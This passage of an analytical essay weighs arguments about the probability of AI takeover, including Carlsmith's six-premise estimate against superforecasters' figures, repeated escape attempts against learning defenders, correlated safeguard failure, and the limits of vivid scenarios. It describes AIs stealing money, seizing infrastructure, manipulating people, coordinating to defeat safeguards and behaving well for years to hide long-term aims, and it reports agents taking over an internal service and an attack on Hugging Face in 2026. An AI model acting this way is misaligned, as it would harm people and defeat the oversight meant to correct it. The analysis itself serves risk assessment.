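Believers can also use the sceptics' reasoning to describe survival as a series of hurdles. If developers release 20 powerful models and each independently has a 97 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all 20 are safe is 54 per cent. Almost any outcome can be described as a chain of necessary steps, so describing it that way doesn't show that it is unlikely.

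### Repeated attempts

If an AI has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding each time it tries, ten independent attempts give it a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails by luck. If the 10 per cent is instead our estimate of the chance that the method works at all, ten attempts are no better than one, because a method that doesn't work will fail every time.

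Defenders also learn from failed attempts. If the first attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and each failure halves the chance of the next, the chance that at least one succeeds never rises above about 19 per cent, however often the AI tries. But AI systems also improve between attempts. If the first has a 1 per cent chance and each later one has double the chance of the one before, the chance that at least one of six succeeds is about 51 per cent. So the overall chance depends mostly on whether defenders or attackers improve faster.

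The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks defenders might well learn fast enough. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) describes a plausible future in which AIs steal money, seize infrastructure and manipulate people on a large scale, and humans contain them each time. The incidents would lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. Nuclear accidents had a similar effect on nuclear power in the United States. Carlsmith also gives reasons this might fail. AI might improve too quickly for people to respond, and careful companies might lose customers to careless ones. An AI with long-term aims might also behave well for years after its release, leaving no failed attempts to learn from.

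OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 fits both possibilities. It quickly restarted its tests after agents took over an internal service, but tightened its monitoring considerably after the attack on Hugging Face became public. Defenders may learn much less from failures they can keep private.

### Unlikely steps and unreliable safeguards

Steckler accepts that an AI trying to seize power by force could overcome any single obstacle, but he considers the worst scenarios improbable because of the "compounding unlikelihood" of everything they require. He adds that removing the physical obstacles would take a long time, during which the world would become more alert to the danger. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky warns against relying on any single safeguard, such as switching off the servers.

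These statements are compatible. If each of four independent safeguards has a 50 per cent chance of failing, relying on any one of them would be foolish, but there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one will hold. Karnofsky therefore needs a further reason to expect them all to fail together, and he assumes that AIs around the world coordinate, including those that people are using for help. If the same misaligned model looks for intruders, checks payments and flies the army's drones, one fault could defeat all three safeguards.

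Steckler's obstacles have less in common. An AI that became better at hacking would still face locked hangars and a shortage of drone parts, so his multiplication is fairly reasonable for today's armed forces. It is less so for an army that had handed most of its work to one company's AI. He also gives no numbers, and "compounding unlikelihood" could describe a chance of one in ten or one in a million, which governments should treat very differently.

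### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith's report divides the argument for existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. Existential catastrophe here means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, whether or not it kills everyone.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good records on shorter-term questions. Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

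| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
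| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | About 5% | About 0.2% |

A takeover needs only the first five premises, whose probabilities multiply to about 5 per cent for Carlsmith and 0.5 per cent for the superforecasters. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three. The fifth lowers their total the most, because their probability for it is only an eighth of Carlsmith's. This premise is that AIs that had already done enormous damage would go on to take control of everything. Carlsmith thought that the world might stop them at that point but that this was far from certain, while the superforecasters gave the world a 95 per cent chance of doing so. Most of the events in low-tech takeover stories fall under this premise.

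When Good Judgment asked the superforecasters directly for the chance that all six premises were true, their answer was 1 per cent, five times the product of their separate answers. The multiple-stage fallacy may explain some of this difference, though multiplying a group's median answers for each premise doesn't necessarily give its median answer for all of them together.

Carlsmith included a shorter version of the argument, with only three premises, in an appendix. He gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again multiply to about 5 per cent. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, gave the same premises 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent, and suspected that even this was too low. The 15-fold difference comes from their disagreement about how hard it is to make AI safe and how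 easily unsafe AI could win, not from the form of the argument, since both used the same three steps.

Carlsmith encouraged readers with different forecasts to substitute their own numbers. Companies now sell agents for many kinds of work, so a reader in 2026 might put the first two premises close to 100 per cent. With Carlsmith's other four numbers unchanged, the result is about 10 per cent. Those four might also need to change, because AI that arrives decades before 2070 leaves less time to make it safe.

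Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith gave a "double-digit" probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future. The later figure is a direct judgement with no deadline, so we can't tell from it which of the six premises had become more likely.

None of these figures is precise. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each premise in 2021, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent, partly depending on his mood. Writing down the premises is useful mainly because it lets people see where they disagree.

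### The motte-and-bailey charge

In a motte-and-bailey argument, someone makes a bold claim, defends only a modest one when challenged, and then returns to the bold one. The name comes from a type of castle where people under attack retreated from a courtyard to a fortified mound. In debates about AI, the modest claim is that advanced AI could do great harm, and the bold one is that it will almost certainly kill everyone. Critics say that the modest claim needs little evidence, since meeting aliens could also do great harm, and that proving it barely supports the bold one.

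*Levels of Doom*, a post on LessWrong, describes another version, in which someone worried about extinction may talk about "existential risk", which also covers futures where people survive without power. The post accuses the other side of the same thing, since someone who wants superintelligence for its own sake may defend it as a practical source of abundance. But it also defends Yudkowsky, saying that many of his arguments still work if AIs care just enough about people to keep them alive. Humanity would still lose control, so an objection that applies only to extinction leaves much of his case unanswered.

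A related complaint is that the arguments keep changing. Carlsmith names Tom Adamczewski, Ben Garfinkel and, at an earlier stage, Richard Ngo among those who have suggested this. Carlsmith agrees that it has happened in some places, but replies that the basic worry has stayed fairly constant. That worry is that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and ones with bad aims might have reason to disempower us. Carlsmith thinks an extremely sudden jump in AI ability was never essential to it.

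The motte-and-bailey charge is fair against anyone who says extinction is nearly certain and supports this with a story about a few rented servers. It doesn't apply to Carlsmith, who published a modest estimate based on a modest argument. It doesn't really apply to Soares either, because his premises about what AI could invent are as bold as his estimate. Even when the charge is fair, it shows only that someone has defended the bold claim badly, and the claim could still be true.

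The word "could" causes part of the confusion, because readers can easily mistake Karnofsky's claim about what AIs would be able to do for a claim about what they are likely to do.

### Whether the low-tech story is a retreat

The history doesn't really support calling the low-tech story a retreat by people who had lost an argument about nanotechnology. Bostrom's 2014 list already included most of the low-tech methods, and Karnofsky's argument from numbers doesn't replace the older argument.

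Karnofsky's separate argument assumes less. It starts from the premise that AI will match skilled people, which is easier to believe than that AI will far surpass everyone. But each later step is then harder to believe, because an AI that is only as capable as skilled people is more likely to get stuck. Soares and Yudkowsky's confidence in their argument therefore doesn't automatically carry over to a low-tech one.

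Carlsmith wrote in a reply to Soares that nanotechnology and biotechnology seemed uniquely frightening, especially if combined with almost unlimited hacking ability. Without them, "the stories get harder to tell", including stories about persuasion, economic productivity or seizing conventional weapons. Carlsmith added that the biggest danger might come from things nobody has thought of yet. Soares answered that unlimited hacking, nanotechnology, biotechnology, direct manipulation of human minds and unknown physics were easily enough to support the argument. Every item on this list goes beyond what a low-tech story allows.

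A weak low-tech story should not reassure someone who already takes the high-tech routes seriously. It describes an additional route, so it can only raise the total probability of takeover or leave it unchanged. For someone who thinks the high-tech routes are impossible, the whole case for takeover risk depends on the low-tech story, which may support only a small probability.

### What a vivid story can show

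A story can show that an outcome is possible if every step is possible and none is left out. This helps rebut the claim that there is no plausible mechanism. It can't show that the outcome is likely, because that depends on what else might happen. Marcus complains that AI 2027 offers no serious analysis of the alternatives, and compares readers' reactions to an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People read about Linda, an outspoken woman concerned about discrimination, and many judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. It can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In the same way, adding details to a takeover story can make it more convincing while making it less likely to happen exactly as told.

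Telling more stories won't produce a probability either, because a writer can invent as many happy endings as disasters. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, examines an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false, and a story about survival can make that answer easier to examine. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) instead supposes that the arrival of human-level AI has gone very badly and asks what could have led to that. This is a good way to find weaknesses while there is time to fix them, but it can't show how likely a disaster is, because it assumes one.

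A story can be evidence about probability if its predictions can be checked. Steckler acknowledges that some writers foresaw the first cases of humans losing control of AI agents, and warns that this makes it tempting to assume the rest of their story will follow. How much those cases should change our estimate depends on how closely the steps are connected. With the four invented hurdles, seeing an AI clear the first raises the chance of takeover from 6 to 12.5 per cent if the hurdles are independent, but from 50 to 100 per cent if a single cause determines whether it clears them all. This may partly explain why Cotra found the Hugging Face attack so much more alarming than Steckler did.
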